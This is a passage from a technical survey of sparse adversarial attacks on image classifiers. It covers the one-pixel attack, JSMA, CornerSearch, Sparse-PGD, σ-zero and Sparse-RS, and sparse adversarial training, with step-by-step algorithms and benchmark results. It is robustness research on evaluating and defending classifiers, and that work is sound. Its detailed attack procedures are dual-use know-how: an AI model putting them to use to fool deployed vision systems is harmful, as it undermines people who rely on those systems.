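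The paper's headline success rates of around 68% come from a version of CIFAR-10 that the competition site Kaggle distributed. Many of its images are rotated, blurred or contain bad pixels, and the experiment included images that the network already misclassified. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, and the untargeted success rates fell to between 23% and 35%. The lower figures are the ones to quote, since an adversarial image has to start from a correct prediction. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) uses the same search settings and also counts only correctly classified images.

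The fall in the targeted rates is harder to interpret, because the runs on the original images also used a smaller population (300) and half as many generations. The hardest of the three networks to fool also changed, from VGG-16 on the Kaggle images to AllConv on the original ones.

Su and colleagues also tried random pixels with random colours on the Kaggle images. This fooled AllConv on 49.70% of them, Network in Network on 41.72% and VGG-16 on 15.57%. They conclude that vulnerable pixels are common in the first two networks. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tries, for which the paper gives two figures, 100 tries per image and 80,000 evaluations. If 100 random tries fool a network on half the images, effective pixels must be common. With 80,000 tries, the attacker would have tried each position about 78 times on average, and the result would be much weaker evidence.

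The ImageNet test used 150 images of 227 × 227 pixels and the same limit of about 40,000 queries. Each image has 51,529 pixels, so the search couldn't have tried every position. Su and colleagues expected longer searches to have higher success rates.

### Choosing pixels by gradient

Two years earlier, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) had used gradients to choose pixels. Its white-box targeted attack is usually called JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack). For each pixel i, it uses the network's derivatives to compute α_i, the rate at which the target class's output rises as the pixel gets brighter, and β_i, the same rate summed over all other classes. A useful pixel has a positive α_i and a negative β_i, and its score is α_i × |β_i|.

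Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds up the α and β values of pairs of pixels and scores each pair. In the paper's example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails one condition, but the pair has α = 4.5 and β = −5.9 and scores 26.55. The attack turns the highest-scoring pair fully white and never restores it, then recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network predicts the target class or the budget runs out.

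Papernot and colleagues tested this attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network, by trying to make it misclassify each of 30,000 MNIST digits as each of the nine wrong classes. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in 64.7% of cases.

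They also checked whether people could still read the digits. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 112 pixels changed (14.29% of the image). Beyond that, accuracy dropped to 71%. So changing 32 pixels, as an average attack does, leaves most digits readable, but changing several hundred would not reliably do so.

Scoring pairs takes a lot of computation for large images. A 28 × 28 image has 306,936 pairs, while a grey 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion, and the attack has to score them again at every step.

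### CornerSearch

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein's CornerSearch tries every pixel in each of the eight corner colours of the RGB cube, instead of using an evolving population or a gradient. If changing any single pixel this way fools the classifier, the attack stops.

Otherwise it ranks the changes by their effect on the scores, once for each rival class and once for wrong classes in general. It then combines changes from the top N of a ranking, choosing the change at rank i with probability

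P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the setting for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the top-ranked change has a probability of 1.99% and the hundredth 0.01%. The attack tries 1,000 random combinations of two changes from each ranking, then 1,000 of three, and so on up to a limit. The choice of combinations does not depend on earlier results, so the attacker can submit them in large batches, and a bad early choice does not harm the rest of the search.

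CornerSearch assumes that changes which help individually also help together. It can't find two pixels that work only as a pair if either ranks below the top 100. Even so, its attacks were much sparser than JSMA's. On a Network in Network classifier for CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of images, changing a median of 2 pixels, compared with 47 for JSMA. On MNIST, the medians were 7 for CornerSearch and 46 for JSMA.

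Croce and Hein also tested a version that makes the changes hard to see. Each pixel can only get brighter or darker, up to a limit that depends on the contrast with its neighbours, and pixels in flat regions can't change at all. Changing ten pixels to any colour reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 2.2%, but changing a hundred pixels under the contrast rule reduced it only to 52.4%.

### What the search costs

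The first phase of CornerSearch takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 401,408 for an ImageNet image. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower than the 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations that differential evolution needed on average to produce an adversarial image on the Kaggle set. The scan also covers all nine wrong classes at once, because every query returns all ten scores. Its only disadvantage is that it ignores colours between the corners.

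On ImageNet the scan alone uses more than forty times the 10,000 queries that Croce and colleagues later set as a limit for their attack. CornerSearch took 3.6 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 953 seconds on a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into nine groups.

Testing every combination of several pixels soon becomes impossible:

| Pixels changed, corner colours only | CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet image |
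|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 401,408 |
| 2 | 33.5 million | 80.6 billion |
| 3 | 91.4 billion | 1.1 × 10^16 |

An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the search space is 49 times as large when the attack changes one pixel, about 2,401 (49²) times as large for two pixels and about 117,649 (49³) times as large for three. Fixing the colours divides the search space by eight for each changed pixel, but it doesn't reduce the number of position sets, so an attacker can still test only a tiny share of them.

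Differential evolution tests only a small share too, but the five-number description suits it badly when there are many pixels. A child that moves a pixel to a new position may lose the benefit of its colour, because a colour that works at one position may do nothing at the next. The order of the pixels in the list is also arbitrary, so with 50 pixels, or 250 numbers, the same image has 50! descriptions. When the algorithm subtracts c from b, it compares the first pixel of one list with the first pixel of the other, though the two may have nothing in common.

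A greedy attack settles one pixel before moving to the next, so it avoids searching over combinations of pixels, but its performance still depends on image size. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that its black-box attack worked better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because the limited number of queries covered only some of the pixels in the larger ImageNet images.

### What a one-pixel result says about a classifier

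The successes show that an attack can work without accumulating many small changes. Croce and Hein traced how very sparse changes spread through a CIFAR-10 network. On average, the changes altered 0.21% of the input values and 19.45% of the units in the last hidden layer.

Gaps in the training data do not fully explain the weakness either. *Exploring Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained five networks on every image that a simple generator of black-and-white pictures could produce, and all five classified every image correctly. It then flipped each pixel of every image, one at a time. All five networks had one-pixel adversarial images, and the great majority of these were not ambiguous.

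However, one pixel is a larger change than it sounds. It makes up 0.098% of a CIFAR-10 image, the same share as 49 pixels of an ImageNet image. The ℓ2 size of a one-pixel change can reach √3 ≈ 1.73, which matches a change of 8/255 to every channel of every pixel. On ImageNet, matching that dense change takes 50 pixels. Successful attacks on the Kaggle images changed each channel by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255. Su and colleagues also overstate their result in one caption, where they write that one pixel suffices for "most of the natural images", although the success rates beside it are 35.20% and 31.40%.

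But a failed search is weak evidence of robustness. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) compared differential evolution with PyCT, a tool that traces the network's computation and solves for inputs that would make the computation take a different path. Each method had 900 seconds per image to find a one-pixel attack, on 100 images for each of five networks. Differential evolution succeeded in 75 of the 500 cases and PyCT in 300. In 236 cases only PyCT succeeded, so anyone relying on differential evolution alone would have wrongly counted those images as safe from one-pixel changes.

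Resistance to dense attacks does not carry over to sparse ones. Croce and Hein attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing up to ten pixels. A network trained against small ℓ∞ changes kept only 10.8% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for one trained on sparse attacks from PGD₀. On MNIST, a 15-pixel attack reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to zero, below the 9.2% of an ordinarily trained network.

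Nearly all these results come from convolutional networks. There is little evidence on transformers, which usually divide an image into blocks and process each block as a unit. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) found that none of its 32 studies had measured whether this division protects against one-pixel changes. In the PyCT comparison, the tool fooled three small transformers in 140 of 300 cases and two convolutional networks in 160 of 200. The transformers may be harder to fool with one pixel, or PyCT may need more than 900 seconds to search them.

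## Sparse-PGD: learning a mask and its colours by gradient

An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't have to test pixels one at a time. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, describe a white-box attack that revises the positions and colours of all k pixels together. It writes the perturbation as a product:

δ = p ⊙ m

Here m is the binary mask, and p holds a proposed change for every channel of every pixel, including pixels outside the current mask. Zhong and Liu call p the magnitude tensor, although its entries can be negative. This is the composition rule with p = x′ − x, except that the attacker updates x′ during the search.

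The product separates the limit on the mask, which must contain at most k ones, from the limit on p, which must keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard dense attack, handles the limit on p easily. It moves each value a fixed step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, then clips it to the valid range. The loss is the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls.

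### Why a 0/1 mask blocks the gradient

Suppose the attacker keeps a score for each pixel and replaces the pixel if its score exceeds 0.5. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 changes neither the mask nor the loss, so the gradient for that score is zero. At exactly 0.5 the mask jumps, and the gradient is undefined. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that gradients vanish in any training that passes through such a threshold.

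If the attacker updated the mask entries directly instead of using scores, a small step would turn a 0 into something like 0.1, and rounding to a valid mask would turn it back into 0.

### One update, step by step

Sparse-PGD gives each pixel i a score s_i, which can be any real number. The scores and colours start at random, and each iteration has five steps:

1. Set the mask to 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere (the top-k projection).
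2. Compute G, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, at the image x + p ⊙ m.
3. For each pixel, compute g_i = σ′(s_i) × Σ_c G_ic p_ic, where c runs over the colour channels. Then add β g/‖g‖₂ to the scores.
4. Move the entries of p by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them.
5. Rebuild the mask and stop if the classifier is now wrong. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, draw new random scores but keep the colours.

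The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and σ′ is its slope. The exact chain rule has one more factor in step 3, the slope of the top-k projection, which is zero or undefined. Zhong and Liu leave this factor out so that the scores receive a usable gradient while the mask in the image stays binary.

The sum in step 3 estimates how much the loss would rise if the mask switched pixel i on with its stored colour. This estimate can be poor. On the ImageNet models in the first section, such predictions barely correlated with the actual effects.

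Step 4 comes in two versions. The restricted version uses G only at the k pixels in the mask, so the other stored colours don't change. The unrestricted version multiplies G by σ(s) instead of by the mask, which lets every stored colour move. The step depends only on the sign of each entry, and σ(s) is always positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change the step's direction. Both versions refine the colours in use, and the unrestricted version also prepares colours for pixels that may enter the mask later. Zhong and Liu run both because the two versions have complementary strengths.

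This example uses a six-pixel grey image, a budget of k = 2 and invented gradient values. With Zhong and Liu's settings, α is 0.25 and β is 0.25 × √6 ≈ 0.61.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value x | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Stored change p | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Score s | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mask m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
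| Loss gradient G | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Score gradient g | 0.016 | 0.071 | −0.011 | 0.137 | −0.016 | 0.038 |
| New score | 1.06 | −0.23 | 0.76 | 1.12 | −1.06 | 0.14 |
| New mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New p, restricted | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.25 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| New p, unrestricted | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.4 | −0.05 | 0.7 |

Pixel 4 has a stored change of −0.3 and a gradient of −2.0, so adding it to the mask should raise the loss by about 0.6. Pixel 3's change lowers the loss, because the attack has darkened the pixel while the loss rises with its brightness. Pixel 4 therefore replaces pixel 3 in the mask. In the restricted version, pixel 4 enters with its old change of −0.3. In the unrestricted version, its change has already moved to −0.4, which makes the pixel black.

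### Where other treatments of the mask get stuck

PGD₀, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, has no scores and keeps the k largest changes after each gradient step. In the six-pixel example, a step of 0.1 × G changes pixel 4 by only 0.2, less than the changes to pixel 1 (0.42) and pixel 3 (0.49), so the projection resets pixel 4 to its clean value. A step of 0.25 × G is large enough for the projection to keep pixel 4, but it then drops pixel 1 instead of pixel 3 because pixel 3 has changed more, even though pixel 1 helps the attacker and pixel 3 does not. Zhong and Liu describe PGD₀ as very likely to get trapped in local optima, and Song, Go and colleagues (2026) agree in *SegPAR*.

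Zhong and Liu tested which parts of their attack fix this, using a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ℓ1 changes and a budget of 20 pixels. PGD₀ without restarts left the classifier with 49.4% robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still labels correctly under attack. Splitting δ into p and m and updating each separately weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding random restarts lowered it further to 18.1%. So the factorisation does not help by itself, and slightly more than half of the total gain over PGD₀ comes from a simple restart rule.

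Fan and co-authors had used the same factorisation in 2020 in an attack called SAPF. He and colleagues describe it as a mixed-integer programme, meaning a problem with both continuous and whole-number variables, with a cap on the number of ones in the mask. SAPF replaces the binary condition with two continuous ones, using a method called ℓp-box ADMM. For p = 2, the conditions on a mask with n entries are

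0 ≤ m_i ≤ 1 for every i, and Σ_i (m_i − ½)² = n/4

Each term of the sum is at most ¼ and reaches ¼ only when m_i is 0 or 1, so a mask that meets both conditions must be binary. ADMM gives each condition its own copy of the mask, then updates the copies in turn and pushes them to match. The second condition describes the surface of a sphere, which isn't convex, so ADMM can converge to a poor mask. It is also slow. Li, Liu and colleagues report in *AutoAdversary* (2022) that their attack was 25 times faster on CIFAR-10.

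AutoAdversary uses a soft mask with values between 0 and 1, and makes it harder as the attack proceeds. For each image it trains a small network H that takes the perturbation as input and returns a score for every channel value. The mask is σ(a × H(δ)), and the attack minimises

adversarial loss + λ × (average mask value)

where the adversarial loss is low when the classifier predicts the target class. Li and colleagues raise the factor a during the attack, from 0.1 to 100 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1 to 10 on ImageNet. With a score of 0.3, the mask entry is 0.507 at a = 0.1, which is hardly a decision. At a = 100 it is practically 1, but its slope is about 10⁻¹¹, so the gradient can no longer change it. If a is too small throughout, the mask never becomes binary. If it is too large from the start, the random initial weights of H choose the pixels and training can't correct them.

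He et al. use a different kind of soft mask. They train one generator network on the whole ImageNet training set, with separate branches for the changes and the mask. During training, a random subset of mask entries passes through the hard threshold, while the rest stay continuous and carry the gradient. They put the ℓ1 penalty on the mask because a penalty on δ shrinks all changes towards zero without making them exactly zero, and the image may no longer fool the classifier once those small changes are rounded away. A penalty on the mask also counts every replaced pixel equally, whatever its new colour, as ℓ0 does.

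This generator needs no gradients from the target model. Attacks built on one network (Inception-v3) fooled another (ResNet-50) on 63.76% of images by changing 0.46% of the pixels. GreedyFool's attacks succeeded on 15.09% of images and changed 0.67% of the pixels.

SAIF, another factorised attack, needs no penalty. It updates both p and m with the Frank-Wolfe method, which finds the point in the permitted set that optimises a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way towards it. According to Zhong and Liu, SAIF gets trapped in local optima and does badly on adversarially trained models. They ran it for 300 iterations per target class, compared with 100 in the original SAIF paper, so the poor results are not obviously due to a short search.

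### σ-zero: a smooth count in place of a mask

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, do without a mask. They replace the count of changed values with the smooth function

Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + 0.001)

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, one of 0.1 adds 0.91, and one of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of values, together with a loss that is zero once the classifier is wrong. With the smooth sum alone, the attack changes every value a little. Cinà and colleagues therefore set all changes smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, and they raise it whenever the current image fools the classifier and lower it otherwise. Like PGD₀, the attack discards the smallest changes, but it doesn't need a fixed k.

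The σ-zero paper compared σ-zero with Sparse-PGD at 1,000 steps each. On four ImageNet models with a budget of 100 channel values, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% to 99.7% of images and the better version of Sparse-PGD on 66.3% to 95.4%. σ-zero's average lead was 9.6 percentage points. The paper counts σ-zero as the best attack in 17 of 18 configurations, all except one CIFAR-10 model, but its figures also show Sparse-RS, a black-box random search, slightly ahead on one MNIST model at a budget of 24 values (98.92% against 98.11%).

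The comparison is fair in computation because the attacks run for the same number of steps. But Cinà and colleagues let attacks change each channel value separately, while Zhong and Liu designed and tuned Sparse-PGD for whole pixels and normally run it for 10,000 steps. The results therefore don't show which attack is stronger when the budget counts whole pixels.

### How much accuracy Sparse-PGD leaves

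Zhong and Liu's main experiment allows 20 changed pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, about 2% of the picture. Besides Sparse-PGD, they test an ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unrestricted version of Sparse-PGD, then the restricted version on the images still classified correctly, then Sparse-RS on those that remain, with up to 10,000 iterations each. All the classifiers below are variants of ResNet-18, and the figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

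| Classifier trained on | No attack | PGD₀ | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.9 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks (PORT) | 84.6 | 21.4 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| ℓ2 attacks (PORT) | 89.8 | 17.2 | 48.0 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| ℓ1 attacks (ℓ1-APGD) | 80.7 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| PGD₀ attacks (with TRADES) | 90.0 | 61.1 | 67.9 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

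Sparse-PGD beats the other white-box attacks in every row, but in the last row the black-box attack finds far more failures. Zhong and Liu attribute this to gradient masking, in which a classifier still makes mistakes but its gradients no longer help an attack find them. The same row shows that a weak attack can greatly overstate robustness. A classifier trained against PGD₀ appears to have a robust accuracy of 61.1% when tested with PGD₀, but its true robust accuracy is at most 4.5%.

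Sparse-PGD also needs fewer steps. Below about 1,000 iterations, it is well ahead of Sparse-RS on every classifier except those trained on sparse attacks, and its lead is larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each version of Sparse-PGD took about 45 minutes, Sparse-RS 59 minutes and PGD₀ 750 minutes. Zhong and Liu ran PGD₀ as one untargeted and nine targeted attacks, each with 300 steps and five restarts, for up to 15,000 steps per image. Sparse-PGD used 10,000, so the extra steps explain only a small part of the difference in running time.

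Gradients are not always a large advantage, though. In semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scene, Song and colleagues report that a decision-based attack limited to about 1,000 queries was competitive with white-box sparse attacks. The decision-based attack changed 2.2% to 4.0% of the pixels.

### Training classifiers against sparse changes

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images and updates the network on the results, so the attack has to be fast. Zhong and Liu use 20 steps of Sparse-PGD and pick the restricted or unrestricted version at random for each batch. They restart only after the mask has stayed unchanged for ten iterations instead of three, because frequent restarts waste steps in such a short search. They also train with a larger pixel budget than they test with, 120 versus 20 on CIFAR-10.

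The basic version is called sAT. A second version, sTRADES, uses the TRADES loss, which combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty for differences between the predictions on the clean and attacked images. Against the ensemble, with 20 pixels changed, sAT kept 36.2% accuracy and sTRADES 61.7%. Against Sparse-PGD alone, they kept 75.3% and 81.7%, so leaving the black-box attack out of the ensemble would have made sAT look about twice as robust as it was. On ImageNet-100, with 200 pixels changed (0.4% of the image), sAT kept 61.2% accuracy.

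Even these lower figures are too high. Zhong and Liu also tested the ImageNet-100 classifier with a variant of the ensemble that places whole patches, and two patches of 10 × 10 pixels cut its accuracy to 10.0%. Two such patches cover at most 200 pixels, so the scattered attack could have produced every perturbed image in that test. The true robust accuracy at 200 pixels is therefore at most about 10%. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where two 3 × 3 patches, covering at most 18 pixels, cut the accuracy of sTRADES to 46.7%. Zhong and Liu take the patch results as evidence that such training fails against unfamiliar kinds of perturbation. Because these patches fall within the scattered-pixel budget, the results also show that the ensemble misses many successful attacks.

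### Training with a single attack step

Training with 20 attack steps took more than five hours on CIFAR-10 and about 325 hours on ImageNet-100. Using one step is faster, but Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that it reduced robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. sAT failed because of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. One such network correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack.

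In dense attacks, catastrophic overfitting comes from changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also holds for sparse attacks by scaling the one-step changes down to various fractions of their size. The network's accuracy never fell below 69.1%, though the ensemble could fool the same network on every image. The one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels, which rescaling could not fix. Several established remedies adjust the size of the change, so they did little.

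Sparse training is also less stable, because the worst set of pixels can change completely after a small update to the network. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the network's weights, and δ₁ and δ₂ the worst perturbations for each. Zhong and colleagues prove that the training gradients at θ₁ and θ₂ differ by at most

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C

where A, B and C depend on how smooth the network is. The middle term can be large even when the two settings are almost identical. On CIFAR-10, two sparse perturbations of 120 pixels can lie √720 ≈ 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance. Two dense ones with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can be at most 3.5 apart, and two with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 at most 1. A large upper limit doesn't prove that the gradient really jumps. But measurements of the loss curvature point the same way, since it was higher for sparse training than for the other norms even with a budget of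 one pixel.

Their method, Fast-LS-ℓ0, smooths the loss in two ways. It mixes the clean and adversarial losses, which shrinks the middle term in proportion to the weight of the adversarial loss. It also replaces the hard label (all probability on one class) with soft labels based on the network's own predictions. The soft labels help more. Mixing the losses alone raised the robust accuracy of one-step training from 0.0% to 2.6%, while soft labels averaged from earlier predictions raised it to 29.3%. The full method combines one-step sTRADES with these averaged labels and random noise on the training images.

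| Training on CIFAR-10 | Time | No attack | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 steps | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps, with averaged labels and noise | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-ℓ0, 1 step | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

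Fast-LS-ℓ0 is slightly more accurate under attack than the original 20-step sTRADES and trains in less than a sixth of the time, but its accuracy on clean images is 7 points lower. Gradient masking also seems weaker, since its accuracies under Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS differ by about 2 points, compared with 20 for the original sTRADES. On ImageNet-100, the one-step method cut training time to about 44 hours. The robust accuracies again come from the scattered-pixel ensemble, so they may be too high for the reason the patch tests revealed. Zhong and colleagues leave patches and other structured perturbations to future work.

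## Sparse-RS: one random search for scattered pixels, patches and frames

Sparse-RS is the black-box attack in the ensemble that Zhong and Liu use to test their classifiers. It needs only class scores, not gradients. The attacker changes an image at random and keeps each change only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. Croce and colleagues based scattered-pixel, patch and frame attacks on this procedure and ran all three on the same two ImageNet networks.

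### The search loop

The attack stores a pair (M, Δ), the positions to change and the values to insert there. The search runs as follows:

1. Choose a random M and Δ, insert Δ into the clean image at M, and query the classifier to get the loss.
2. Modify the pair at random to get M′ and Δ′.
3. Insert Δ′ into the clean image at M′ and query again.
4. If the loss has fallen, replace M and Δ with M′ and Δ′. Otherwise keep the old pair.
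5. Return to step 2 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

Suppose the current pair changes pixels 4, 17 and 30 and has a loss of 1.2. The first proposal swaps pixel 17 for a yellow pixel 52. The loss rises to 1.5, so the attacker rejects the swap. The next proposal swaps pixel 4 for a black pixel 61, and the loss falls to 0.9. The attacker continues from pixels 61, 17 and 30. Each proposal changes exactly the permitted number of pixels, so the search stays within the budget and needs no projection.

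For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin, so the attack succeeds once the loss falls below zero. The highest-scoring wrong class can change during the search. For an attack on a chosen target class t, the loss is the cross-entropy

−f_t + log Σ_r exp(f_r)

where f_r is the score of class r. This equals minus the logarithm of the target's softmax probability. The untargeted margin would not work here, because it also falls when some other wrong class gains.

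Sparse-RS always uses the whole budget. In the scattered version, it changes k pixels and gives each one a random corner colour. A successful run shows that k pixels are enough, but not whether fewer would be. To find out, the attacker has to run the search again with a smaller k.

On ImageNet, choosing the corner at random is only slightly less effective than using the corner given by the sign of the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the gradient's corner made a new pixel 1.06 to 1.22 times as likely to lower the margin as a random corner did on ImageNet models, and 1.3 to 3.0 times as likely on publicly available CIFAR-10 models.

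### What each version may change

| | Scattered pixels | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions M | Swap some pixels for others | Move the whole square | Fixed |
| Values Δ | Random corner colours for the new pixels | Recolour a small square inside the patch | Recolour a piece of the frame |
| How proposals shrink | Fewer pixels swapped | Shorter moves, smaller squares | Smaller pieces |

In the scattered version, each proposal removes a share α of the pixels in M and adds the same number from outside. With k = 50 and the settings for untargeted ImageNet attacks, α starts at 0.15, so the first 50 proposals swap seven or eight pixels each. The share then falls in steps, and from query 4,000 the search swaps one pixel at a time. A pixel keeps its colour while it stays in M, so to recolour it the search has to drop it and pick it again later.

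Large swaps early in the search lower the loss quickly, and small swaps later refine a nearly successful set. Croce and colleagues also tried swapping a constant share of the set at every step. A small share still fooled the network on most images but needed more queries, and a large share lowered the success rate.

The patch version, Patch-RS, changes either the patch's position or its content in each proposal. Untargeted attacks make four content changes for every move. A move shifts the patch by a random distance in each direction, at first up to 168 pixels, and this limit shrinks steadily to zero. The patch starts as a black square covered with 1,000 random coloured squares, and each content change paints one more square in a corner colour. In a 20 × 20 patch, the new square's side is about 13 pixels at first and one pixel later on. The last changes alter single colour channels.

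The content rule comes from Square Attack, an earlier random search for dense perturbations by some of the same researchers. The rule suits patches but not thin frames, because a two-pixel frame has no room for a square larger than 2 × 2. Frame-RS therefore lets the square extend beyond the frame. It picks a random frame pixel as one corner of the square and recolours only the part that overlaps the frame, usually a short strip. In the first half of the search, the squares are at least three pixels wide, so they never fit inside a two-pixel frame.

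Frame-RS overwrites the existing border and searches for a new frame for each image, while Żołna and colleagues compute one frame in advance for use on any image or video.

### Fifty scattered pixels on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, using at most 10,000 queries and changing at most 50 pixels per image. The table shows the robust error, the share of all images that the network misclassifies under attack.

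| Attack | Access to the network | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE | Gradients | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| JSMA-CE, estimated gradients | Scores | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| PGD₀ | Gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD₀, estimated gradients | Scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| CornerSearch (100 images, 600,000 queries) | Scores | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Robust error includes the images a network misclassifies without any attack, which here is just under a quarter of the images. Among the images the networks first classified correctly, Sparse-RS fooled VGG on 97.6% and ResNet on 94.6%. The same calculation gives about 83% and 76% for PGD₀, so the gap between the two attacks is wider than the gap between their robust errors.

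The attack usually needed far fewer than 10,000 queries. On VGG, the mean was 737 and the median 88. Failed runs, counted as 10,000 queries each, account for about a third of that mean. With a budget of 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG on every image, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. At 25 queries, each proposal still swaps 22 or 23 of the 150 pixels, so half the attacks succeeded before the search began making finer changes.

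The success rate varied little between random seeds. Over ten runs on VGG with 50 pixels, it averaged 97.4% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

Targeted attacks needed many more queries than untargeted ones. With 150 pixels and a limit of 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS reached a random target class on 98.2% of images for VGG and 95.6% for ResNet, with medians of 4,914 and 6,960 queries. PGD₀ reached the target on 62.8% and 67.8% of images with white-box access, but on only 0.4% and 1.4% with estimated gradients.

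### How a blind search can be quick

Even when the search swaps only one of 50 pixels, there are about 20 million possible proposals (50 pixels to drop × 50,126 to add × 8 colours). A run of 10,000 queries can test only 0.05% of them.

Croce and colleagues explain the speed with a linear model in which each of d features has one possible change, and the changes lower the loss by different amounts. The attacker swaps one feature at a time and wants k features that all belong to the best m. If the current set already contains i of these, a random swap adds another with probability

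(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k)

The first factor is the chance of dropping a feature outside the best m, and the second is the chance of picking a new one from the best m. Adding up the expected waiting times gives

E = k(d − k) × Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)), with i running from 0 to k − 1

For d = 50,176 and k = 50, finding the best 50 features takes about 4.1 million queries on average. Finding any 50 of the best 500 takes about 24,500, and any 50 of the best 5,000 about 2,300. Measuring every feature separately would take about 50,000. Random search therefore takes few queries when many sets of pixels can fool the classifier and the attacker doesn't need the best one. The low medians on ImageNet suggest that such sets are common there, though real networks are not linear.

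The rule for keeping changes matters as much as the number of good pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a similar model in which 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful and the attacker needs ten of them among the 20 it changes. A blind search needs about 300 steps if it keeps only improvements, but succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps if it accepts every proposal.

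### Why it beat white-box attacks

A black-box attack with more computation can outperform a white-box attack that stops early or searches badly. For example, JSMA-CE, an adaptation of the greedy pixel attack by Papernot and co-authors, did worse with exact gradients than with estimated ones. This is because the exact version chooses up to 50 pixels in a single pass and never revises them, while the other builds a new 50-pixel candidate every ten queries, up to about 1,000 candidates in total.

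The comparison with PGD₀ was fairer, since PGD₀ ran for 2,000 steps. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, this is equivalent to 6,000 queries. PGD₀ was still at a disadvantage because, as the previous section explained, gradients predict the effect of full-range changes poorly and the projection tends to keep the same pixels. Sparse-RS measures the true effect of each proposal and never moves to a worse image.

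In the original tests, Sparse-RS had a smaller lead over white-box attacks when the budget counted channel values instead of pixels. With 50 values, its robust errors were 92.8% on VGG and 88.8% on ResNet, against 89.6% and 87.2% for PDPGD, a white-box attack. In targeted attacks with 150 values, PDPGD did better on both networks, with 94.2% on ResNet against 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

### Did later gradient attacks reverse the result?

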